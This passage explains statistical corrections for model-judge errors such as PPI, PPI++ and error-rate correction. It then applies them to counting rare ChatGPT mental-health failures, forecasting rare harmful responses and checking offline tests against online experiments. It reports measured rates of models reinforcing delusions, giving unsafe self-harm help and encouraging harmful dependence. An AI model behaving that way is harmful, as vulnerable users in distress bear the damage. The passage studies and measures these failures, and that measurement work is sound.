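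Var(θ) = [ s(1 − s) / n + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR) / b + (1 − θ)² × TNR(1 − TNR) / g ] / (TPR + TNR − 1)²

Suppose the team in the example judged 1,000 outputs. The margin of error around 12.5% would be 3.1 percentage points if the team knew both rates exactly, but 7.2 if it estimated them from 100 bad and 100 good outputs.

Most of the added uncertainty comes from the true negative rate, because most outputs are good and a small error in that rate affects all of them. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend labeling a few outputs of each kind first and then dividing the remaining labels unevenly. Under their rule, the team would label 40 bad and 160 good outputs, which would reduce the margin to 6.1 points. The team must not pick its bad outputs from those the judge flagged, because that would make the true positive rate look too high.

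The squared denominator makes the formula unstable for weak judges. The next table uses the same true failure rate of 12.5%, with 1,000 judged outputs and 100 labels of each kind.

| TPR and TNR | Denominator | Effect of a 1-point change in the flagged share | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.25 points | ±7 points |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1.7 points | ±12 points |
| 70% | 0.4 | 2.5 points | ±21 points |
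| 60% | 0.2 | 5 points | ±45 points |
| 50% | 0 | No estimate possible | No estimate possible |

A judge with both rates at 50% flags good and bad outputs equally often, so its flags contain no information. The formula can also return impossible values. If a judge with both rates at 90% happens to flag only 8% of outputs, the estimate is −2.5%, which Lee and colleagues would report as zero.

If the team had labeled 200 random outputs and ignored the judge, its margin would have been 4.6 points, smaller than any in the table. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge does better than the same number of human labels alone. With unlimited judged outputs, a judge with both rates at 90% does better only if the true failure rate is between 17% and 83%, and a judge whose two rates are equal and below about 85% never does better.

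Seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, all failed to meet the condition when tested on human preferences between chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. People often disagree about these preferences, as they do on MT-Bench, so a judge that answers a narrower question may do better.

### Adding the average human correction

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, uses the human labels differently. The average human verdict always equals the average judge verdict plus the average difference between them. A team can calculate the judge's average from all the outputs and estimate the difference from a random labeled sample:

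estimate = judge's average on all outputs + average of (human − judge) on the labeled sample

Suppose the judge flags 20% of 1,000 outputs. In a random sample of 100 of them, it flags 22% and people find failures in 15%. The estimated failure rate is 20% + (15% − 22%), or 13%. The judge flagged a larger share of the sample than of all 1,000 outputs, so the sample probably has a slightly higher failure rate than the full set. Subtracting that 2-point difference from the 15% that people found also gives 13%.

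If people label a random sample of posts, the corrected estimate is right on average no matter how bad the judge is. A judge that flags too many posts does so both in the sample and overall, so the two errors cancel. The team doesn't need to know why the judge makes mistakes, and the method also works for scores from 1 to 5.

A bad judge can still make the estimate less precise, because plain PPI treats each extra flag as one extra failure. The counts below are one way the 100 labels could turn out.

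| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person finds a failure | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| Person finds none | 9 | 76 | 85 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

Only 13 of the 22 flagged outputs (59%) are failures, as are 2 of the 78 passed ones (3%). Each extra flag therefore means only about 0.57 extra failures (13/22 − 2/78), so subtracting the full 2 points is too much.

*PPI++* (2023) adds a weight, λ, to fix this:

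estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all outputs − judge's average on the sample)

With λ = 0 the team ignores the judge, and with λ = 1 it uses plain PPI. The best value here is the covariance of the human and judge verdicts divided by the variance of the judge's verdicts. For pass/fail verdicts this is exactly the 0.57 from the table, so the estimate is 15% − 0.57 × 2%, or 13.9%. (If the labeled outputs are not among those that supply the judge's overall average, the formula also divides λ by 1 + n/N, where n is the number of labels and N the number of other outputs.)

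Applying every method to the same data gives the following results.

| Method | Estimated failure rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | 20.0% | ±2.5 points |
| Human labels only | 15.0% | ±7.0 points |
| Error-rate correction | 12.4% | ±8.7 points |
| Plain PPI | 13.0% | ±6.4 points |
| PPI++ | 13.9% | ±5.5 points |

The raw judge has the smallest margin, but that margin covers only sampling error, not the judge's own errors. Plain PPI is only slightly more precise than the human labels alone. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), plain PPI becomes less precise than the human labels when the variance of the judge's verdicts is more than twice their covariance with the human labels, which here means a λ below 0.5. λ is often that low when failures are rare. If 5% of outputs are failures, a judge that correctly classifies 90% of failures and 90%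 of acceptable outputs has a λ of only 0.32.

The researcher with the 860 posts can use the 30 human grades per topic to correct the judge's scores for each topic separately. PPI was designed for averages, and Arawjo adapted it to the rank-based test in the example. The corrected test gives a p-value of 0.31 and shows no significant difference between any two topics. When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random selections of posts to label, the corrected test showed a false difference in 5% of them. The median kappa was 0.63, so the judges usually seemed trustworthy.

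### How many labels a judge replaces

Testing only the human grades would also have protected the researcher from the false finding. A corrected judge is useful because it adds precision, which a team can express as an effective sample size. If people label n of N judged items, and ρ is the correlation between human and judge scores, then with PPI++

effective sample size = n / [ 1 − ρ² (1 − n/N) ]

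With 100 labels among 1,000 items, a squared correlation of 0.4 gives an effective sample size of 100 / (1 − 0.4 × 0.9), or 156 labels. A squared correlation of 0.6 gives 217. Even with unlimited judged outputs, these would rise to only 167 and 250.

For the posts, the squared correlation was 0.42, so the 30 grades per topic gave about as much precision as 47 grades would have alone. That is still a small sample. A comparison of two topics with 47 grades each has 80% power only if their true averages differ by at least about 0.58 standard deviations. The corrected result could not have ruled out a smaller real difference without the trained raters' scores.

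Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per group and a squared correlation of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. He considers a judge with a squared correlation below 0.2 too poor to use. These thresholds are rules of thumb, and the right ones depend on the cost of labels. Going from 30 to 47 effective grades is valuable if a doctor spends 20 minutes on each grade, but hardly worth building a judge for if each takes a few seconds.

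A judge's correlation with people also depends on how common failures are. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, write it for pass/fail verdicts as

ρ² = (TPR + TNR − 1)² × θ(1 − θ) / [ s(1 − s) ]

where s is again the flagged share. The table uses this formula to calculate what 100 labels among 1,000 outputs are worth with two different judges.

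| True failure rate | TPR 90%, TNR 90% | TPR 90%, TNR 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 236 labels | 356 labels |
| 12.5% | 165 labels | 373 labels |
| 5% | 129 labels | 292 labels |
| 1% | 106 labels | 161 labels |

When 1% of outputs are failures, the judge with a 90% true negative rate adds almost nothing because about 11 of every 12 flags are false alarms. A team measuring a rare failure should therefore improve its judge's true negative rate first.

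*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis by Dorner and colleagues that puts upper limits on these savings, assuming the best possible λ. The formula above shows how such a limit can arise. Suppose a judge makes at least as many errors as the product it grades. The failures the judge misses count as errors for both. The judge's remaining errors are false alarms, and the product's are the failures the judge catches. There must therefore be at least as many false alarms as caught failures, so at least half the judge's flags are wrong.

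In that case, ρ² is always less than 0.5 if the judge does better than chance and the failure rate is below 50%. So even with unlimited judging, the labels can't be worth more than twice as many labels used without the judge. For example, if a product fails 10% of the time and both of the judge's rates are 90%, ρ² is 0.39, and 100 labels with the judge are worth at most 164 without it.

This limit matters most to a company that uses its best model both in the product and as the judge. It doesn't apply if judging is easier than doing the task. A judge that has the correct answer, or that checks only whether an assistant asked for confirmation, can be right much more often than the product.

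### When there are too few labels to choose the weight

*PPI++* promises an estimate that is never worse than human labels alone. Mani and colleagues show that this holds only with many labels. A team has to estimate λ from the same small set of labels, and with a weak judge the errors in λ can cost more precision than the judge adds. For normally distributed scores, the correlation must be at least

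1 / √(n − 2)

for PPI++ to help. This is 0.28 with 15 labels, 0.19 with 30 and 0.10 with 100. These are low thresholds, and a judge that meets Arawjo's standard has a correlation of at least 0.63. Most teams with a decent judge and 30 labels should therefore benefit, although for pass/fail verdicts the exact threshold also depends on how common failures are.

A more serious problem is that choosing λ and calculating the interval from the same labels tends to make the interval too narrow. Mani and colleagues suggest splitting the labels in half, choosing λ on one half and calculating the estimate on the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates. With 30 labels, this raises the threshold to 0.28 because each λ is chosen from only 15 of them.

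### Choosing between the corrections

Researchers disagree about which correction to use. Chen, Lu and colleagues favour PPI++ in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). They prove that for large samples, plain PPI is always more precise than the error-rate correction unless the judge is perfect, and that for pass/fail verdicts no standard method is more precise than PPI++ with the best λ. The error-rate correction is less precise because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. In the example with 100 labels, it does not use the 15% failure rate that people found in a random sample.

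Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on Chatbot Arena data, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to judge answers from three pairs of models. With human labels for a tenth of the comparisons, the 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for plain PPI, and 76 to 96 for the error-rate correction. The 41 to 49 human labels alone would give intervals only about 24 to 26 points wide under the ordinary formula. The judges were too weak to help, and the experiment mainly shows how much a poor correction can widen the intervals.

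Lee and colleagues prefer the error-rate correction because it still works if the failure rate has changed since people labeled the calibration set. Suppose 25% of outputs were failures then and 12.5% are now, and the judge still correctly classifies 90% of failures and 90% of acceptable outputs. The judge flagged 30% then and flags 20% now. Plain PPI subtracts the old 5-point difference and gives 15%. PPI++ relies more on the old human labels and gives about 18%. The error-rate correction gives the right answer, 12.5%, because it doesn't use the old failure rate. Ignoring that rate also makes it less precise in ordinary use.

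This protection depends on the judge's two rates staying the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when they don't. Measuring a judge once and using the same rates for every model it grades saves collecting a new set of labels each time. Fiedler tried this on two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's.

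With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma's raw score was 12.7 points below Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened the gap to 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49. The judge was almost useless on Gemma's answers, where TPR + TNR − 1 was 0.09, but better on Qwen's, where it was 0.38. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed most of the bias, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points.

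PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7 that excludes the true difference. Across two judges and two labeling budgets, three of its four intervals did so. These four results come from the same questions and overlapping labels, so a single unlucky sample could explain them. Fiedler advises reporting TPR + TNR − 1 for each model with a confidence interval, and making weaker claims when that value is low or differs between models.

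Shen and colleagues accept some bias in exchange for precision. They estimate the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, but restrict the error rates to a range that is plausible given the human labels. In their experiments, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++, which is like having 10% more labels. Estimating separately for outputs with higher and lower judge confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%, like having 43% more labels.

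The gains were largest with few labels, when teams most need them. If the ranges are wrong, the estimate stays biased no matter how many outputs the judge grades. When failures are rare, the false alarm rate matters most. If 5% of outputs are failures, a 1-point error in the false alarm rate biases the estimate as much as a 19-point error in the true positive rate.

Sometimes a team only needs to show that the failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts that limit into a share of outputs flagged by the judge. If the limit is 10% and the judge correctly classifies 90% of failures and 90% of acceptable outputs, it would flag 18% of outputs from a product exactly at the limit. The test then subtracts a margin for the uncertainty in the judge's two rates. With 10,000 judged outputs and 200 human labels, 20 of them failures, the product would pass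 at the 5% significance level if the judge flagged fewer than about 14.5% of outputs, which corresponds to a failure rate of 5.6%. With the 200 human labels alone, the product would pass with a failure rate below 6.5%, so using this judge makes the test harder to pass.

Feng and colleagues found that tests based on PPI were usually better than theirs at recognising products that met the limit. They keep the two error rates in their method because a team can use them to see what is wrong with its judge. They claim in their abstract to control the risk of passing a bad product even with finite samples, but the bound in their theorem includes an extra error that disappears only as the samples grow. They acknowledge that the test may be inaccurate when labels are very few or failures are rare.

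PPI++ is the best default for a team that can label a random sample of current outputs, and the team can report the judge's two error rates alongside the estimate. The error-rate correction makes sense when the labels are older, the failure rate has probably changed, and the team has good reason to believe the judge's behaviour has not. If the judge is weak, human labels alone are simpler and about as precise.

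### What makes a correction fail

PPI assumes that the labeled outputs were chosen at random, so it gives wrong results if people label the ones that look most suspicious. In the earlier example, 59% of the flagged outputs were failures. If people had labeled only flagged outputs, the judge's average on the sample would have been 100%, and plain PPI would have estimated a failure rate of 20% + (59% − 100%), or −21%. A less extreme selection would give a wrong answer that looks plausible. The team can correct for the selection by weighting the labels, as in the insurance example, if every output had some chance of being selected and the team knows that chance. The error-rate correction can use labels from outputs chosen for being good or bad, but not from outputs chosen because of the judge's verdict.

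If a team keeps revising its judge's prompt until the judge agrees with all 50 labeled outputs, the measured correction is zero. PPI then returns the judge's raw average with an interval that is much too narrow. Every method in this section has this problem, so the team needs calibration labels that it did not use to write the prompt or choose the judge.

*Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) measured a similar effect in simulations by fitting a statistical model to the same labels that later corrected it. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time with 200 labels, and 94% of the time with 400. Using separate parts of the data for fitting and correcting raised coverage to 94% even with 200 labels.

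Perfect agreement on fresh labels also doesn't prove that the judge is always right, because the labeled outputs may not include any that it would get wrong. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary items to each group, here one false alarm and one missed failure, similar to the adjustment in the Bonett-Price interval.

PPI needs labels from the same mix of outputs that the team wants to measure, while the error-rate correction needs only the judge's two error rates to stay the same. A new version of the product can violate both conditions. To compare versions or groups, people have to label outputs from each one. If both versions answer the same requests, people should label both answers to each request they select.

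All the corrections adjust the judge toward the human verdicts, so they can't fix a mistake that people make consistently. If physicians overlook some of the omissions in clinical notes, the corrected omission rate will also be too low. Random mistakes in scores on a scale mostly widen the interval, but random mistakes in pass/fail verdicts can also shift the average. When 5% of outputs are failures, a person who wrongly fails 2% of the good ones adds 1.9 percentage points to the measured failure rate.

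## Measuring rare failures in conversations about mental health

The corrections for a model judge's errors become much less reliable when a team counts something that occurs in only a few in ten thousand messages. OpenAI faced this problem when it estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis.

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. It published the table's estimates later that month in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

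| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI says these estimates are initial and may change significantly. The categories overlap, so the rows can't be added. According to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, the shares correspond to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million of more than 800 million weekly users.

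The share of users is higher than the share of messages because one message is enough to count a user for the week. If affected users sent as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages would show signs of psychosis or mania. The same calculation doesn't work for suicide, because the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

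### How often ChatGPT responds badly

These figures describe users, not ChatGPT's performance. A message that mentions suicide is not a failure of the product, but a response that helps the user plan it is. The two are related by

bad responses as a share of all responses = prevalence × share of those messages that get a bad response

If 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts and ChatGPT answers 4% of them badly, 2 in every 100,000 responses are bad. This rate could double because more people in distress start using ChatGPT, even if the model behaves as before.

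OpenAI did not publish the share of these messages that got a bad response. It estimated only that the update had reduced undesired responses in real use by 65% for mental health and for suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance, compared with the August version. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%.

OpenAI researchers later published absolute rates for newer models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). They used a model judge to grade about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. The table shows bad responses per 100,000.

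| Type of bad response | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforces delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Gives unsafe help with suicide or self-harm | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Encourages harmful dependence on ChatGPT | 12.6 | 32.1 |

The increase in the first row is only from about 7 responses to 36, so it could be due to chance. The increase in the last row, from about 25 responses to 225, is too large to be due to chance. Some of it may not be due to the new model, however, because Williams and colleagues found that rates also shifted from week to week while the same model was in use.

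Dividing these rates by the 2025 prevalence figures would give misleading results. For emotional reliance, the result would be 32 bad responses for every 30 messages showing attachment, which is possible only because ChatGPT can encourage dependence in someone who has shown no sign of it. The two sets of figures also cover different periods and models. The 2026 sample left out temporary chats and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People may be especially likely to choose those settings when they discuss suicide, so the true rates could be higher.

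### Why most flags are false alarms

To count rare messages, a company needs an automated detector. OpenAI has not published its detector's error rates, so suppose a detector correctly flags 90% of messages that show signs of suicidal thoughts and wrongly flags 1% of all others. If 0.05% of messages show these signs, a million messages would divide as follows.

| | Detector flags | Detector passes | Total |
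|---|---|---|---|
| Signs present | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| No signs | 9,995 | 989,505 | 999,500 |
| Total | 10,445 | 989,555 | 1,000,000 |

The detector flags 1.04% of messages, about 20 times the true share, and only 4% of its flags are correct. Ordinary messages outnumber real cases by 2,000 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false flags than there are real cases. OpenAI acknowledges this base-rate problem in a footnote, comparing the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

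The error-rate correction from the previous section recovers the true failure rate if the team knows the false-alarm rate exactly: (0.010445 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.05%. But almost all the flags are false alarms, so a small error in the false-alarm rate greatly changes the estimate.

| False-alarm rate used in the correction | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.16% |
| 1.0% | 0.05% |
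| 1.1% | −0.06% |

If the false-alarm rate is 1.1%, false alarms alone should produce more flags than the detector raised, so the correction gives an impossible negative prevalence. Labeling 10,000 ordinary messages would measure a false-alarm rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, which is too imprecise to tell the three rows apart. Estimating the prevalence to within 0.02 percentage points would take about 1.2 million labels.

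If a stricter detector wrongly flagged only 1 in 10,000 ordinary messages and still caught 90% of real cases, 82% of its flags would be correct. But a stricter threshold usually misses more, and OpenAI writes that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases.

Estimates per user are even more sensitive to false alarms, because each message is another chance for one. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 messages, with independent errors, and each user sends 50 messages a week. It would wrongly flag about 0.05% of users each week, not far below the 0.07% that OpenAI reports for psychosis or mania.

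### Finding what the detector missed

A team can avoid relying on the false-alarm rate by having people check a random sample of the flagged messages. If they check 1,000 of the 10,445 and find 43 real cases, the team can estimate that about 450 of the flags are correct.

This doesn't show how many real cases the detector missed. If it missed 50, the prevalence is 0.05%, but if it missed 5,000, the prevalence is 0.55%. The flagged messages would look the same either way. So people also have to label a random sample of unflagged messages, and the team has to weight each group by its size, as in the insurance example. Statisticians call this two-stage, or two-phase, sampling.

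The second sample, drawn from unflagged messages, takes a long time to label. If 50 of the 989,555 unflagged messages are missed cases, a reader would find about one per 20,000 messages, or one every 165 hours at 30 seconds per message. If the team labels only 1,000 unflagged messages and finds no missed cases, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3,000 missed cases overall, which would raise the prevalence to 0.34%.

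The team can save time by using the detector's scores to divide the unflagged messages again. Suppose that 20,000 messages scored just below the threshold and contain 45 of the 50 missed cases. Readers who label 4,000 of them will find about nine. The team still needs a random sample of the remaining messages, because the detector may give very low scores to cases written in slang it doesn't recognise. If readers label 10,000 of the remaining messages and find no cases, that group could still contain about 290, so the prevalence could be as high as 0.08%. This design takes 15,000 labels, including the 1,000 flagged messages, or 125 hours of reading.

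When real cases are rare, even occasional mistakes by human readers can also distort the estimate. A reader who wrongly marks 1 in 1,000 ordinary messages would add about 990 false cases, almost twice the real total, so a second person should check every case found among the unflagged messages. Reading such messages is distressing, and there may be too few people to do it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content in ChatGPT messages.

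### What the clinicians and the automated tests found

OpenAI tested whether the October update improved ChatGPT's responses by using difficult conversations instead of random ones. Psychiatrists and psychologists graded more than 1,800 responses from the new and older models, and a model judge graded responses in separate tests with more than 1,000 conversations each.

| Topic | Clinicians: reduction in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o | Automated score, August GPT-5 | Automated score, October GPT-5 |
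|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 39% (n = 677) | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% (n = 630) | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% (n = 507) | 50% | 97% |

In the automated evaluation, undesired responses on mental health fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of almost 90%, compared with the 39% reduction the clinicians found. The judge may have been too lenient, but the baselines also differed. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated evaluation compared it with the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI could have tested the judge by having it grade the same responses as the clinicians and reporting how often they agreed.

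The clinicians' percentage reductions are also hard to interpret without the underlying rates. A 39% reduction could be a fall from 50% to 30.5% or from 10% to 6.1%. If half of the 677 responses came from each model, the first fall would be far outside the margin of error, but the second could be due to chance.

Clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of responses. This would correspond to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54 if half of the responses were undesirable, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if a fifth were. OpenAI describes the agreement as fair. Some of the disagreement may reflect different professional views about how to help someone in crisis.

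### Why hard tests don't measure prevalence

Hard tests are useful because they produce enough failures to compare models. In random traffic, detecting a fall from 5 bad responses per 100,000 to 2.5 with 80% power would take about 940,000 responses per model. On a hard test, detecting a fall from 20% to 10% with the same power would take about 200 per model.

The failure rate on a hard test doesn't measure how often users encounter the failure. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 gave unsafe responses to 1.3% of challenging self-harm prompts. In real use, the rate was 3.7 per 100,000, about 350 times lower. The two rates can also change differently between models. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, unsafe responses to the challenging prompts rose from 5.1% to 7.2%, while the rate in real use barely changed, from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000.

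The way a team chooses the hard cases can also favour the newer model. Suppose an older and a newer model each fail on 10% of conversations, independently of each other. On a test made up of the older model's failures, the older model would score 0% and the newer one 90%, although they are equally good overall.

OpenAI explains in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it built the mental-health and emotional-reliance tests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. Some of the rise from 27% to 92% may therefore come from this selection. The estimated 65% reduction in failures during real use suggests that the model did improve, though by less than it did on the tests. A fairer comparison would use hard cases chosen without looking at either model's responses.

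### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Even a very large random sample can miss the rarest failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from a few hundred or a thousand test queries.

A query that produces a harmful response once in 1,000 attempts will probably look safe if a tester tries it once. The researchers therefore measure each query's probability p of producing a harmful response, either by sampling many responses or by calculating it from the model's token probabilities. They convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which increases with p.

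Next, they plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, predicts that for many distributions these points will lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for the riskiest of n queries:

−ln p(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

C and k come from the fitted line. In the made-up example below, the first two rows are test results and the last two are forecasts. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by 0.75.

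| Number of queries | −ln p for the riskiest query | Chance of a harmful response to that query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 1 in 178 |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 1 in 49 |

The forecast assumes that the test queries come from the same mix as the later ones, and that the ten riskiest already follow the pattern of the extreme cases. It would miss a new kind of conversation that behaves differently from anything in the test.

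Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using up to 1,000 test queries to forecast the risk from the riskiest of up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have been very far off. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time.

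The researchers did not test mental-health conversations, so the same accuracy may not hold for them. The base-rate problem would also return. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, p will appear to be about 1 in 100 even for a perfectly safe conversation, and the judge's mistakes will hide any smaller risk.

A newer method reaches rare behavior in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generated random prompts, kept those with the most extreme responses, created variations of them, and repeated the process. If each stage keeps the top tenth, three stages reach behavior with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. They used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long responses. But their prompts were artificial strings of tokens, and they cautioned that the probabilities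 don't estimate how common the behavior is in real use.

### Criticism and access to the data

In a commentary published by Georgetown Law (2025), three former US consumer-protection officials criticised OpenAI for not describing its method in detail, not explaining why its report left out problems such as substance abuse, and not committing to regular updates. They also questioned how independent the clinicians were and called for independent audits.

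The objection about the method is serious because, as the false-alarm example shows, an error of a tenth of a percentage point can be larger than the prevalence. Without the detector's error rates, the number of human labels and a confidence interval, outsiders can't tell whether the 0.07% is accurate to within a tenth of its value or only to within a factor of ten.

The tests are also hard to assess. OpenAI made the mental-health and emotional-reliance tests part of its standard pre-release checks starting with GPT-5.1, but the software developer Simon Willison complained that the model's documentation gave "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests contained.

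OpenAI's public replies have only partly addressed these points. SigmaLive's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT mental health data amid scrutiny* reports that when the BBC asked how many people were affected, the company replied that the small percentage represents a meaningful number of people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced tests that simulate long conversations but gave no new prevalence figures. The rates published by Williams and colleagues are more substantial because they include sample sizes and definitions, but they measure ChatGPT's responses, not how many users are in distress.

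Outsiders still can't check any of these figures against the original conversations. Two of the OpenAI researchers, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), acknowledge in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that privacy generally prevents companies from sharing such conversations. They tested a substitute, WildChat, which is a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They had newer models write a new final response to each of about 100,000 conversations, then compared the rates of bad responses with the rates in real use. On average, the WildChat rates were off by a factor of about three.

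An outside researcher could use this method to spot large differences between models, but it is poorly suited to mental health. At a rate of 5 per 100,000, the sample would contain about five bad responses, and the Wilson interval would run from 2 to 12 per 100,000 even if the conversations were representative. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages, which is too short to show how ChatGPT responds after weeks of worsening delusions. An auditor working inside OpenAI's systems could label random samples of flagged and unflagged messages and publish the counts without releasing anyone's conversations.

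## Comparing test scores with results in real use

OpenAI's October update improved ChatGPT's responses about mental health more on an automated test than in real use. A team that chooses between versions by their test scores needs to know how well those scores predict performance after release. It can check this by comparing the scores with the results of an online experiment.

### Search results for shoppers in India

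Amazon researchers compared test scores with results in real use for a shopping app in India, where many people type Hindi words in Latin script and the search engine often misunderstands these queries. They had a language model rewrite queries in plain English before the search. One version translated the query and corrected its spelling. Another also kept words such as "kurti", a kind of tunic, because the product listings use them. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) summarises the evaluation, and *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) describes it in full.

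The metric was precision at K, the share of the first K results that are relevant. If three of the first four products fit the query, precision at 4 is 75%. Human and model judges label one product at a time, but the metric gives one score per query, so the team has to compute each query's score before averaging or making any corrections. The results for one query tend to be good or bad together, as with similar support tickets.

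The judge also gives a probability that each product is relevant, for example 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6 for the first four results. The method lists all 2⁴ = 16 combinations of relevant and irrelevant results, computes the probability of each, and averages their precision, weighted by those probabilities. This is feasible because the method considers only the results shown. A catalogue of millions of products would have far too many combinations. For precision at K, a team can skip the list because the answer is always the plain average of the judge's probabilities, here 0.65. Prediction-powered inference then uses the human-labeled queries to correct the judge's average.

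On a public set of difficult shopping queries, 30 human-labeled queries gave a standard error of 4.45 points. Adding the judge's scores on 60,000 unlabeled queries reduced it to 3.50, about what 48 human-labeled queries would give alone. But another table in the full paper lists a standard error of 4.45 for the same judge and unlabeled queries, which is no improvement over the human labels alone. The paper does not explain the difference.

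For the shopping app, experts spent two hours labeling results for 100 queries, and the judge scored about 8,400 more. The table shows precision at 4 under a strict definition of relevance, next to the change in daily sales in the online experiment. The researchers disguised the baseline, so the gaps between versions matter more than the absolute values.

| Version | Human labels only | Raw judge | Corrected estimate | Daily sales |
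|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original search | 61.1% | 74.9% | 55.3% | – |
| Simple rewriting | 65.7% | 77.4% | 60.3% | +4.07% |
| Elaborate rewriting | 63.6% | 77.6% | 59.4% | +1.74% |

The corrected estimates put both rewriting versions well ahead of the original search, and sales rose with both. The estimates are much weaker evidence for choosing between the two versions. The researchers computed precision at 1, 2 and 4 under a strict and a loose definition of relevance, and each version led in three of the six cases, never by more than 0.9 points. They report no standard errors for these estimates, but scaling the standard error of 3.50 points from the public data to 100 labels gives about 1.9 points for each version, which is larger than any of the differences between them.

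Divekar and Majumder write that their method correctly predicted the winner, but they also say that the elaborate version at first looked better offline. The version in the experiment also included a word-by-word correction that their description of the offline test does not mention, and they give no confidence intervals for sales. The offline test was good enough to justify trying query rewriting on real customers, but the team still needed the experiment to choose a version.

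### Relevance labels inside Pinterest's experiments

Pinterest uses a model to judge the relevance of search results in its online experiments. Clicks alone can mislead a search team, because people click more on whatever appears at the top, and a change can increase clicks while filling the top positions with irrelevant images. *Advancing Relevance Measurement with Vision-Language Models for Web-Scale Search* (Wang, Whitworth and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on about 800,000 human-labeled pairs of queries and posts. The model rates each of the first 25 results for a query from 1 to 5. These ratings are combined into a score of at most 1, using a weighted average that counts higher positions more.

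The smallest change in relevance that an experiment could reliably detect fell from between 1.3% and 1.5% to 0.25% or less. This minimum detectable effect comes from the power calculation used for the ticket classifier, solved for the difference:

MDE = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2σ² / n) / average score

where n is the number of queries and σ the standard deviation of their scores. Most of the variation was between queries, since some topics have much better content than others. Pinterest therefore divided queries by topic and popularity and sampled each group separately. With 2,000 queries, this lowered σ from 0.184 to 0.096, which is worth as much as having 3.7 times as many queries. The design had been impractical with human labels, which cost about 10 cents each. The model's labels cost a five-thousandth of that.

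Raising the sample to 5,000 queries lowered the reported σ again, to 0.061. A standard deviation should not shrink as the sample grows, but a standard error would shrink by almost exactly this much. If the figures are standard errors, the two changes explain a threefold improvement and leave the rest of the reported sixfold improvement unexplained.

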